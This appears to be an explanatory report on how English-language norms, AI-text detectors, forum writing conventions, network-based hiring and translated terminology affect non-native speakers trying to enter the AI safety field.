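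A researcher who follows the forum's recommendation and discloses that an LLM redrafted a post may still lose some readers before they start it. One regular commenter on the policy said he probably wouldn't read a post if an LLM had written half the words. Others thought that only the quality of the ideas mattered.

### Do detectors misjudge non-native writers?

The best-known evidence of bias in AI-text detectors is now old. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by non-native speakers. According to Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026), the detectors wrongly attributed an average of 61.3% of the essays to AI, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. For essays by American eighth-graders, the average was 5.1%.

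Many early detectors looked for predictable text. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens, the average surprise, or entropy, is

H = −(1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens).

Detectors usually use perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. LLM text tends to score low because the model picks likely words. Writing by someone with a small English vocabulary also tends to score low, so detectors can mistake it for LLM text. When Liang's team asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the false-positive rate fell to 11.6%. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) also reports that simplifying the American essays' vocabulary made the detectors flag more of them.

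The comparison was weak because the two sets of essays came from different tests, and their writers differed in age as well as language. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) repeated it in Czech in *Different Time, Different Language*. They confirmed that the non-native writing in the original English essays was more predictable, with an average entropy of 2.50 against 2.99 for the native writing. In Czech, the non-native essays were less predictable, averaging 3.48 against 3.19 for essays by native schoolchildren. Czech has complicated word endings, and learners' mistakes with them raise entropy more than their limited vocabulary lowers it.

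Al Ali and colleagues then tested three kinds of detector, including a commercial one, and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. This is good evidence that such bias isn't inevitable, but it doesn't settle whether detectors are biased in English, where small vocabularies had the larger effect.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used English manuscripts by non-native academics, each in two versions, one before and one after a native-speaking editor had worked on it. They had 135,389 pairs. For the texts from before ChatGPT, any verdict of "AI" was almost certainly wrong. Thirteen publicly available detectors, used with their standard settings, gave these kinds of results:

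| Detector | Original texts wrongly flagged | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A non-native academic's risk of a false accusation therefore depends heavily on which detector the reader uses. Paying a human editor can raise or lower that risk. But Park and colleagues had no comparison group of native speakers, so a false-positive rate of 93% may show only that a detector is useless on academic prose, whoever wrote it. They also tested no commercial detectors, and one of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

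Current commercial detectors seem better. The study of admissions essays tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT and found very low false-positive rates for "AI" verdicts. When the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts, Pangram's rate was much higher, while GPTZero's rose only a little unless they also accepted less confident verdicts. This is a reason to be careful with labels such as "partly AI-written", though the study didn't break down its results by first language.

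Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, has reported that its false positives differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words (cited in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, 2026). This is the company's account of its own product. If it holds more widely, non-native writers would be most at risk of false positives in forum comments and short answers on application forms, which are what newcomers write.

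None of this helps the LessWrong commenter much, because an LLM had edited the removed comment, and a perfect detector would catch every such case. Schnell points out that recognizing machine-like text is different from establishing how someone produced it, and a reader can't tell from a score whose idea it was. Better detectors will protect people who write without help but also expose more of the people who use an LLM only to correct their English.

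### Translation instead of polishing

Machine translation lets a researcher skip writing in English. Since February 2026, arXiv has required a full English version of every paper. It previously accepted papers in other languages if they had an English abstract. Ten years ago, the new rule would have meant weeks of extra work or a large translation bill. An author can now produce a draft translation in minutes, which makes the requirement much easier to defend. The full English version also lets moderators and readers everywhere examine the whole argument.

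One objection is that an author is responsible for a translation they may be unable to check. Mandarin verbs don't mark tense, for example, so a translator has to decide whether a model "deceived" its evaluators or "deceives" them. The first reports an event and the second describes a tendency, a difference safety researchers would care about. Another objection is that only people writing in other languages have to translate, since a Californian doesn't have to supply a Chinese version for readers in Chengdu. The immediate effect on AI safety is probably small, because most of the field's papers were already in English.

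A translated paper may then conflict with rules against machine-written prose. For example, an author might use machine translation because a repository asks for English, then post an extract on a forum whose detector flags it. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but a researcher in São Paulo who relies on translation has to satisfy both.

Speech is harder to translate than text because of timing. A human interpreter or a translation program needs to hear part of a sentence before translating it. In Japanese, where the verb comes last, they may have to wait for nearly the whole sentence. A short delay does little harm in a lecture, but in a course discussion with eight other people, somebody else may have answered by the time the translation arrives. Live captions would help people follow an argument, but the philosophers who held back questions at English-language events had a different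 difficulty, and many of them already spoke English very well.

Kusumegi and colleagues suggest a more hopeful possibility for future research, that LLMs might pass on the informal knowledge researchers usually get from colleagues and explain one field's jargon to people from another. This seems plausible for simple matters. A chatbot could tell Linh that LessWrong authors often begin with a note on how confident they are, but she would have to write her own note because the chatbot has no way to measure her confidence.

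## Does the field's way of arguing shut people out?

Linh could correct every grammatical mistake in her first forum post and still come across as an outsider. The field's idiom developed largely on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and people learn it mostly by reading many posts. The evidence about the idiom comes from inside the field, unlike the figures on reading and writing times, but much of it is testimony or criticism. No one seems to have measured whether the idiom puts off non-native speakers more than other newcomers.

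### What forum prose looks like

Some forum posts open with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident the writer is. *Epistemic status*, an explainer posted on the EA Forum in 2022, suggests mentioning possible biases, relevant qualifications, the hours spent and who commented on the draft. Its examples include a consultant's admission of relying on just five projects and a note that reads only "Divine revelation." According to Appleton, a designer who writes about online publishing, Scott Alexander of the blog Slate Star Codex was among the first well-known bloggers to write such notes, and the blogger Gwern gives each post a numerical certainty rating. Some regular users treat the phrase as a synonym for confidence, while others say it covers the reasons for that confidence, such as "this is in the textbooks".

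Writers also attach probabilities to their beliefs. For *Norms and features for the Forum*, an EA Forum user sampled 20 highly rated posts and guessed that about 30% of such posts had significant reasoning problems. The user was 90% sure that the true figure was between 10% and 50%. Twenty posts can't support much more precision. If six of them had such problems, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 16% to 48%.

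A crux is a consideration that would change the writer's conclusion if it turned out differently. Forum writers try to name their cruxes so that critics know which points to challenge. They also rely on thought experiments, such as Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a machine that destroys humanity to get material for more paperclips. Other references require more familiarity with the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent researchers credit Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, including a very long Harry Potter fan fiction, with helping to bring them into the field.

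Criticism is public and quick. When someone posted the abstract of an academic paper on LessWrong, a reader replied that it was fairly hard to read and that its main point was hard to find. The person who posted it explained that the paper wasn't theirs.

### One argument, written twice

Suppose Giulia, a professor of administrative law in Bologna, wants to argue for outside inspection of AI models. She might write this, as might plenty of lawyers in English-speaking countries:

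> The supervision of artificial intelligence belongs to the long history of industrial safety. Since the steam boiler, states have recognized that manufacturers cannot judge their own products, and the most respected scholars of administrative law regard independent inspection as a condition of public trust. Experience in aviation and medicine confirms the principle. An independent inspectorate for advanced AI systems is therefore indispensable.

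In the forum manner, it might become:

> *Epistemic status: fairly confident in the main claim, unsure about the details. I teach administrative law and have no machine-learning background. I spent about 15 hours on this, and a colleague who read the draft disagreed with half of it.*
>
> I think governments should send outside inspectors to test the most capable AI models before release, mainly because companies have an incentive to overlook problems in their own products. I'd put 80% on inspectors finding serious problems that the companies' own tests miss, and that's my crux. If inspectors with full access tested ten models and found nothing new, I'd drop to about 40% and probably stop arguing for this. I don't put much weight on the comparison with aviation, because aircraft designs change more slowly. Where am I going wrong?

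A forum reader would find little to evaluate in the first version. Giulia doesn't explain what evidence would change her mind or how much her case depends on aviation, and her appeal to respected scholars sounds like a request to defer. But another lawyer would recognize the steam boiler as a familiar starting point for the history of safety law and easily identify the unnamed scholars, so a few lines would be enough to remind them of a whole literature that the forum reader might miss.

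The second version gives critics more to dispute, including the numbers. By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is under one hypothesis as under the other. Going from 80% to 40% cuts the odds sixfold, from 4:1 to 2:3, so Giulia is claiming that ten clean inspections would be six times as likely if she were wrong about inspectors as if she were right. A reader could reasonably answer that ten clean inspections should change her mind much more. But she may have picked 80% only because the format seemed to require a number.

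The rewrite also loses the part of Giulia's argument about public trust. She argued that a company shouldn't judge its own products for much the same reason that a judge shouldn't hear her own case, even if she would rule fairly. On that view, inspectors are useful even when they find nothing. The forum version replaces this principle with a prediction about how many faults inspectors will find, because a prediction is easier to quantify. A careful forum writer could have kept the point about trust, but nothing in the usual checklist calls for it.

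### Where people pick up the habits

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied this culture in a 2024 paper for the journal First Monday, whose abstract the LessWrong reader found hard to read. They describe AI safety, in roughly the narrow sense, as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. According to a talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center, they identify four sites where the community makes and passes on its culture: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. All four plausibly teach style as well as content. Someone who enters an essay competition, for instance, learns from the winning entries what the judges consider a good argument.

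On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described how the team did its research. They started with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropy of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and looked at the careers site of 80,000 Hours. Ahmed has also interviewed people in the community. Many had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or statistics, with some from philosophy and physics, and they had read the same few books, among them Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They posted research on forums without peer review and built on one another's work very quickly. Their shared education and reading let them write briefly and still understand one another, but make their work hard to follow for someone like a lawyer from Bologna.

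This kind of study can describe habits but can't show how many people left because of them, and the team didn't set out to study language. Ahmed is also openly critical of the field. The editors of the journal issue told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they had collected critical papers that were struggling to get published, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. That review process was itself slightly insular, which is a weakness in a paper about an insular community, but it doesn't make the paper's description wrong.

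### Testimony from two non-native speakers

A Russian-speaking editor with fifteen years in Russian-language media, now living in the United States, gave a personal account of entering AI safety in 2026. The editor accepts that stating uncertainty and exposing assumptions have value, but calls them a local dialect that people in the field mistake for neutral rationality. Someone who learned to show authority through synthesis may seem to reason worse when they only reason differently. Mid-career people have particular difficulty because they have to unlearn part of what made them effective elsewhere.

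The editor offers this as one person's view and gives no case in which a reviewer demonstrably confused style with quality. Giulia's paragraph also suggests a limit to the argument. Her first version leaves out information that a critic needs, so a reader has a reason besides dialect to prefer the second. The editor wrote with translation help from Claude, which LessWrong's rules would probably have required them to label.

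After speaking at a 2023 conference in Boston, a co-director of EA Switzerland who comes from France argued on the EA Forum that non-native speakers sound less convincing in English, so fewer of them become leading voices. In the co-director's view, native speakers then shape the movement's discussions, and grantmakers favor people and projects they find easy to understand. The co-director once heard that a Swiss project was hard to assess because nobody knew how selective it was, whereas the funders had a better sense of American ones. This account is also testimony, and it gives no count to support the co-director's impression that native speakers are overrepresented.

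One reader replied that communicating in English is among the most important skills for these jobs, so the predominance of native speakers is no more of a problem than the predominance of tall people in basketball. Another answered that academics and startup founders need English about as much but seem to be more linguistically diverse. The basketball comparison works fairly well for a spokesperson. It works less well for a mathematician, who can get help with English from a co-author or an editor, while a short player can't get help with height. It also doesn't excuse a funder for misjudging a good project in Zurich.

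### English-speaking experts don't know the terms either

If the idiom were mainly a problem of English, AI experts who publish in English should have little trouble with it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked such experts to rate their familiarity with terms for the field's concepts on a five-point scale. The survey went by email to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who answered, about two-thirds were academics and roughly one in ten worked on AI safety.

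| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
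| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random field | A way to model how many variables depend on one another | 41% |

The last two terms come from ordinary machine learning, and the safety researchers knew such concepts slightly less well than the others did. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that was the share who knew it fairly well or well.)

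The idea behind instrumental convergence seems to be more widely known than the term. Although 63% barely knew the term, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems. A newcomer who describes the idea in plain words therefore has a decent chance of being understood outside the field, though possibly a worse chance within it.

Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the concepts. Among experts who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. But worried people are also more likely to read about safety. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and their views barely changed. This was a weak test because the reading took minutes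 and only 87 people finished it. Still, some experts understood the style of argument and disliked it. One objected to extrapolating from a graph, saying that anyone with "a scientific brain" would know not to.

The response rate was only about 10%, and people interested in safety may have been more willing to answer, so the true level of unfamiliarity could be higher. The results show that the vocabulary is unfamiliar to many experts. Native English speakers can at least look up the terms and read the explanations faster, but Field collected no data on first language, so the survey can't show whether they were also more likely to know the terms already.

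### Publishing outside the universities

Machine-learning experts may be unfamiliar with some AI safety ideas partly because safety researchers discuss many of them outside the usual machine-learning venues. According to the publication Transformer, young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the safety field's institutions. In 2023, David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons safety researchers outside academia had given him for not publishing in machine-learning venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were busy and nobody wanted to write them.

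On the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, writing in this idiom is close to an entry requirement. To join, even professional alignment researchers need the trust of existing members, which they may earn, according to the site, by posting a lot of excellent alignment work on LessWrong. A computer scientist in Jakarta with ten good conference papers would have to start again in another genre, for readers who aren't obliged to read the work.

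AI safety researchers have good reasons to bypass academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and overworked computer science reviewers increasingly leave the reviewing to ChatGPT. A forum post can get a careful answer the same day. But researchers outside the AI safety community see less of the work published this way. Some specialists in natural language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models keep rediscovering methods that academics have already published. Transformer is not hostile to the field, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of AI safety.

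The separation also appears in authorship. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analyzed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The total is higher than both because each collaboration between the communities lowers both groups' figures but counts only once in the total. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the communities.

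Those numbers probably overstate how isolated individuals are, because half of the authors with at least two papers had published on both subjects or on a mixture of them. The numbers also leave out forum posts and preprints, and they cover only the split from AI ethics, which is one part of academia. Ethics researchers were slightly less inward-looking than safety researchers, but the difference is so small that insularity seems common among specialists.

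### What the norms are good for

A reader can check a claim more easily if the writer has said how sure they are and why. This matters most when the writer is famous, because it gives others permission to disagree. The explainer on status notes also argues that they help prevent information cascades. Suppose Ben believes something only because Ana does. Carla sees two people agreeing and agrees too, which makes Ana and Ben more confident. All three are now relying on Ana's reasons, which nobody has examined. If Ben had written "I'm just going by what Ana thinks", Carla would have known to count the two of them as one opinion.

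An epistemic status note can also let people publish work that they would otherwise hide. Zuegel's *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* describes an essay on Singapore that sat in a folder for years because its author wasn't confident in the conclusion. Non-native speakers may have an extra reason to like the convention, because the difference between "may" and "may well" is easy to get wrong, while a probability such as 70% means the same in English and Portuguese.

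The norms have also helped unknown writers. Gwern and Scott Alexander built large readerships under pen names, which would be difficult in a law journal. But credentials still matter. The explainer recommends mentioning a relevant doctorate or friends in the field who agreed with the argument, and a newcomer may have neither.

Epistemic status notes also don't always make readers more careful. *Communicate your epistemic status shifts* quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who wondered what effect a "60%" confidence note has when 5,000 words of aggressive argument follow it. Readers might conclude that a writer this self-critical must be right.

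### Learning the norms without the tastes

Some of the norms are easy to turn into instructions. *Epistemic Effort*, a LessWrong post, tells people to write their draft, consider spending a timed five minutes trying to refine or refute the idea, and then state at the top how much effort they made. People can follow these steps without having read Yudkowsky. In *Epistemic Status*, Krycho says he took the practice of adding confidence notes to his own website from the rationalists, so people outside the group can adopt it, at least if they speak English. A commenter on the EA Forum's explainer proposed replacing the label with "How sure I am of this", which would translate easily into most languages.

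The group's tastes are harder to write down. *Feature idea epistemic status*, a LessWrong proposal for a standard epistemic status field, complains that authors mostly use these notes to show how witty and subversive they are. A newcomer who follows the instructions will write something sober, but one who imitates the popular examples will have to be funny in a second language and guess which thought experiments people still take seriously and how harsh a reply can be before it counts as rude.

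*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that reading group members may skim the texts and accept the conclusions without understanding the arguments. A course leader who mistakes fluency in the field's vocabulary for good reasoning will miss this. It would be safer to ask participants for the best objection to the week's reading, in whatever words they like.

No one appears to have tested whether forum readers favor posts for their stated probabilities and cruxes or for their jargon. The two-version test suggested for Linh's application would work here too. Researchers could replace the jargon in newcomers' posts with ordinary words and leave the probabilities and cruxes in. If readers rated the plain versions as highly as the originals, a two-page guide to stating probabilities and cruxes might remove much of the barrier.

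A guide like that would help Giulia explain how sure she is and what would change her mind. But some of her readers would still have to learn how lawyers argue before they could see that a principle about who may judge whom doesn't depend on how many faults an inspector finds.

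## Do social circles in the Bay Area and London decide who gets a career?

Personal connections matter a great deal in AI safety hiring, although employers also advertise jobs and test applicants they don't know. The evidence comes mostly from interviews and first-person accounts by people in the field, along with some journalism about the Bay Area and much less about London. No one seems to have published the share of new employees who already knew somebody at the organization, so it's impossible to say how many careers depend on connections.

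### How friendship turns into work

In Berkeley, colleagues are often neighbors. *An EA's Guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* lists several alignment organizations there, including Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and says that most senior or heavily involved members of the local effective altruism community work on AI safety. Many of them live in group houses. An online board lists vacant rooms, but *Index of rationalist groups in the Bay July 2024* (2024) suggests that asking people in the area is probably the best way to find one. In London, researchers from several organizations share an office called LISA.

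Suppose Maya moves into a Berkeley group house, and a housemate mentions that her team will hire an engineer next month. Maya asks what the team is stuck on, spends two weekends on a small version of the problem, and shows the housemate her results. When the job opens, the housemate tells the manager that Maya is careful and easy to work with. Nobody has cheated, and the praise may be accurate. But Linh, the engineer in Da Nang, learns about the job a month later than Maya, even though she sees the advertisement on the day it appears.

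Outsiders can join these circles by turning up. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic about AI risk that people could find through an event listing and attend without an invitation. A couple of dozen people came from startups, large technology companies, nonprofits and activist groups. The organizer chose a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. Newcomers still had to be in San Francisco on a Sunday afternoon and comfortable arguing in English.

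### Fair to applicants, unfair to everyone else

An employer can treat all applicants equally and still favor people with friends in the field. A person's chance of getting a job is the chance that they hear of it and apply, multiplied by the chance that the employer then picks them. Suppose 1,000 people could do a job equally well, and the employer chooses among the applicants by a perfectly fair test:

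| | Friends in the field | No friends in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 100 | 900 |
| Share who hear in time and apply | 60% | 10% |
| Applicants | 60 | 90 |
| Chance of the job after applying | 1 in 150 | 1 in 150 |
| Chance of the job overall | 1 in 250 | 1 in 1,500 |

A qualified person with friends in the field is six times as likely to get the job as one without, even though a comparison of applicants from the two groups would show no bias. Over many such rounds, the tenth of qualified people who have these friends would get 40% of the jobs. If a recommendation also doubled an applicant's chance compared with a stranger's, people with friends in the field would be twelve times as likely to get the job, and they would get 57% of the jobs.

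Better advertising would help more than a fairer test. If half of the 900 applied, the people with friends would get only about 12% of the jobs. But the employer would then have 510 applications to read instead of 150, and real employers already struggle with the number they get. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an EA Forum article based on 25 interviews, reports 670 applications for a single post. Its estimates of how long employers spend on each candidate range from 30 seconds to about five minutes. At five minutes each, 670 applications would take 56 hours to read, so a manager has good reason to start with the people a colleague has mentioned.

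The 670 applications also suggest that people far outside any one circle of friends hear about some jobs. For those jobs, a recommendation probably matters more than hearing about the opening early.

### What hiring managers trust

In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that employers relied most on having worked directly with a candidate, or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Both gave them much richer evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Employers needed that evidence because few senior researchers had time to supervise. A manager who can't train anyone wants a person who needs little help, and hiring the wrong person has serious consequences. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found much the same demand for people who can work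 independently from the start.

MATS Research was summarizing impressions and gave no counts. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because its fellowship supplies the kind of reference that employers say they want. But an employer's own advice supports the same conclusion. *Building a high talent density organization*, written for the nonprofit SaferAI, recommends searching through employees' networks and asking training programs for names, because the best candidates probably won't answer an advertisement. This is sensible for one employer with one vacancy, but if every employer does it, people unknown in the field will have few ways to enter it.

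A reference is most useful when the reader knows how the referee usually rates people. A professor in Hanoi might call a student her best in ten years, but a manager in Berkeley who has never met the professor can't tell whether she says that every year. One person MATS Research interviewed complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Foreign applicants can therefore lose out even if the manager has no prejudice against them.

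*New talent is coming to AI safety* adds that five people involved in hiring described questions about candidates' values that in practice rewarded attending events, joining known programs and using the right vocabulary. Three organizations had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. Most of the job seekers in the article came forward after reading an earlier piece by the same writers, so frustrated people may be overrepresented among them, but the hiring side's admissions are harder to dismiss.

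Fellowships can give a stranger a trusted referee within a few months. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) asked 38 leaders how people should prepare for jobs, and several named BlueDot's courses, MATS, and fellowships such as Pivotal and those of the Centre for the Governance of AI, both based in London. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026, so plenty of newcomers will get a referee this way, but it estimates that many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Fellowships reduce the need for friends if reviewers choose mainly on the applicants' work, but if reviewers rely on references, applicants need those friends to get into a fellowship.

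According to the same review, personal connections are the most promising route for generalists, who run operations or organize programs, because most fellowships select for research skills. Its author got into the field through a six-month fellowship in the Bay Area that provided a mentor and helped build connections.

*Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* is a first-hand account by a candidate who reached the final stages at several organizations in 2022, never got an offer, and later ran hiring at Apollo Research. The candidate thinks the organizations probably chose correctly every time. This testimony is useful because it comes from someone with a reason to complain, but it is weak evidence about how fairly employers treated people they turned away after 30 seconds.

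### Money between friends

Early funders had even less evidence for judging people than employers do now. Campos and Schiff explain in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the field had no university programs, standard credentials or record of success, so funders had to back people without the usual signs of credibility. Knowing someone personally was one of the few substitutes. Introductions also mattered. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

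The best-documented case of close ties involves a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy disclosed in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as its director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The funder expected the two staffs' informal relationships and shared location in San Francisco to help them communicate.

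None of this shows that OpenAI got the grant because of friendship. OpenAI made the first approach, and Open Philanthropy published a long strategic case for the grant. But a researcher in São Paulo with an equally good idea would have had no such relationships to help her explain it.

Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* requires staff who investigate grants to declare family members, partners, close friends and mentors who might be involved. The funder may then bring in an independent reviewer or remove the investigator from the case. These rules guard against favoring friends who apply, but they don't help applicants whom no investigator has met. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that only a few dozen grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide.

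Outsiders also can't count how many grants go to acquaintances. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the funder generally stopped publishing relationships between its staff and grantees in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures, partly to protect both groups' privacy. Privacy is a fair concern, but the funder could publish totals without naming anyone.

### Houses, parties and dependence

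Living with the right people can help a career in the wider AI industry too. In September 2026, The New York Times identified at least ten group houses, some with more than 40 people waiting for each room (*The AI party house where Silicon Valley networking has a dark side*). A woman who spent a few months at AGI House, a mansion south of San Francisco, said it had helped her career because she met executives she probably wouldn't have met otherwise.

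Police had logged 37 incidents at the mansion since 2022, at least 17 of them related to complaints about large parties and events. In another incident, a woman told police that a male resident had pressured her to have sex. The police record confirms her complaint but doesn't establish what happened. The house serves AI founders and engineers in general, so its record isn't evidence about AI safety groups.

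Closer to the field, seven women connected to effective altruism told TIME they had experienced misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. These are allegations, not court findings. One of the women had written that men controlled most access to funding and opportunities in the movement. In *I’m a 22-year-old woman involved in Effective Altruism*, the writer recalls a man at a conference afterparty saying he had booked a one-on-one meeting with someone because he found her attractive. Newcomers go to these meetings for advice and contacts.

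Such behavior can affect a woman's career because, as a newcomer, she may depend on the man involved. If he could be her housemate, her referee and a reviewer of her next grant, she risks a lot by turning him down or reporting him. Even small complaints can feel risky. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes a job seeker who held back criticism of an organization that was also a reference and in close contact with other possible employers. A woman who has just arrived from abroad probably has fewer friends outside the circle to turn to.

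The social scene also excludes people for more ordinary reasons. Someone who doesn't drink, has children to put to bed or dislikes parties will miss out on contacts, however good their English is.

Hosts can choose to invite outsiders. In July 2026, nearly 60 online video creators lived rent-free at Lighthaven, a converted Berkeley hotel that the rationalist community uses as its conference center and clubhouse. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that MIRI paid part of the cost, and that AI safety experts, including Yudkowsky, visited throughout the month. Women are usually scarce at Lighthaven, but that month the reporter was surrounded by them. A similar month for researchers who have never worked in the Bay Area would give them the contacts that residents make over dinner.

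### Conferences in a second language

Many effective altruism conferences and AI safety workshops take place mainly in English, without routine interpretation. *How Do Language Barriers in EA Conferences Hinder Global Collaboration* asked EA Forum readers whether anyone had measured the effect, and proposed a service of Spanish–English interpreters trained in AI safety terms. Without that training, an interpreter might first hear a term like "corrigibility" during a talk and have only a couple of seconds to translate it.

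Interpreters could cover talks much more easily than private conversations. Suppose 20 Spanish speakers attend a weekend conference and each has 15 half-hour meetings with English speakers. Those meetings would take 150 hours of interpreting, compared with perhaps 12 for the main stage. A manager may also not want to mention an unannounced job, or doubts about a colleague, in front of an interpreter.

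Linh could watch the talks by livestream, and unlike in the hall, she could pause the recording and turn on subtitles. But nobody at the conference would learn that she asks good questions, and she wouldn't be sitting beside someone who might suggest an employer. Even if she attended in person, she might hold back her questions, as many of the surveyed philosophers had.

Organizers could let people send questions in writing before a meeting. Slower speakers would have time to prepare, and the people they meet could judge them on more than fluency. Regional conferences in countries such as Mexico and Colombia let people make contacts in Spanish. The EA Forum writer believes ideas from these events often fail to reach the wider movement, but offers no data. For someone looking for work, it matters more whether people who can offer jobs or grants attend.

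### Open calls and work tests

The best argument for relying on trusted contacts is that some AI safety work is sensitive. An employee may see unreleased models or learn how to get dangerous answers out of them, and an interview is a poor test of discretion. References are also harder to fake than applications. A recruiter quoted in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their résumés. LLMs make such applications easier to write.

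This is a good reason to ask former colleagues about a candidate, but a much weaker reason to rely on an impression formed at a party. Employers could also check references only after an anonymous first round, which would at least let Linh show what she can do before anyone asked who knew her.

In a work test, applicants do a sample of the job. One organization found that candidates with impressive résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well. But tests can take too long or be badly designed. One professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including eight hours of tests and a work trial. Another applicant's test measured a different skill from the main one in the job description. Tests that require several days in person also bring back the advantage of living nearby.

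Even when graders can't see an applicant's name, her English still affects her score. Suppose a two-hour test includes reading that takes a native speaker 40 minutes. An applicant who reads at the pace of the philosophers with B2 English would need 73 minutes, leaving her 47 minutes to answer instead of 80. Unless the job requires fast reading in English, a generous time limit would make the test fairer.

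Other proposals would help people without connections get noticed. *Fill out this census* invites anyone interested in reducing AI risk to share their details with people who are hiring, and more than 150 organizations and individuals received the results of an earlier, broader survey. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that fellowships share the names of applicants they nearly accepted, so another program could invite them straight to an interview. MATS Research recommends that mentors complete a standard evaluation of each fellow's judgment, speed, communication and independence. It also reports that some organizations want four-week trials, which could assess four or five times as many people as the usual three-month fellowship. If these trials were remote, Linh could gain a referee without leaving Da Nang.

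### The records that would settle it

Employers and fellowships could answer much of this question by asking applicants, after each decision, how they heard of the opening, whom they knew there, whether anyone recommended them, where they lived and what their first language was. They could then publish how far each group got. Asking how applicants heard of the opening is essential because, as in the invented example, applicants from two groups can succeed at equal rates even when qualified people in one group are six times as likely to succeed as those in the other.

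Recommended applicants may be better than others, so a fair comparison would need people with similar scores on an anonymous test. If those with a recommendation still got twice as many offers, employers would be giving it a lot of weight beyond the test score, though some of that might reflect things a test can't measure, such as reliability. Most AI safety organizations hire too few people to learn much from their own records, so they would have to pool them. For example, if 8 of an organization's 20 new employees had come through friends, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

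## How are "alignment", "safety" and "corrigibility" translated?

The main terms in AI safety have no exact equivalents in many languages, and a poor translation can lead newcomers to the wrong field. A student in Munich who searches for *KI-Sicherheit*, the usual German for "AI safety", may well find courses on protecting company networks. Evidence on how the terms are translated comes mainly from published usage, such as laws, engineering standards and the names of institutes, along with one small survey. No one seems to have measured whether a translated term has brought people into the field or kept them out.

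### The translator's options

The simplest option is to borrow the English word. Japanese writers spell "alignment" as *arainmento*, in the script they use for foreign words. The borrowed word has few misleading associations, and readers who learn it can use it to find the English literature. But readers who don't know English can't work out its meaning from the word itself, and it marks the idea as foreign.

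A calque translates a word part by part. "Corrigibility" becomes *Korrigierbarkeit* in German, from the equivalents of "correct", "-able" and "-ness". Readers can work out what the parts mean, but these may not convey the technical meaning.

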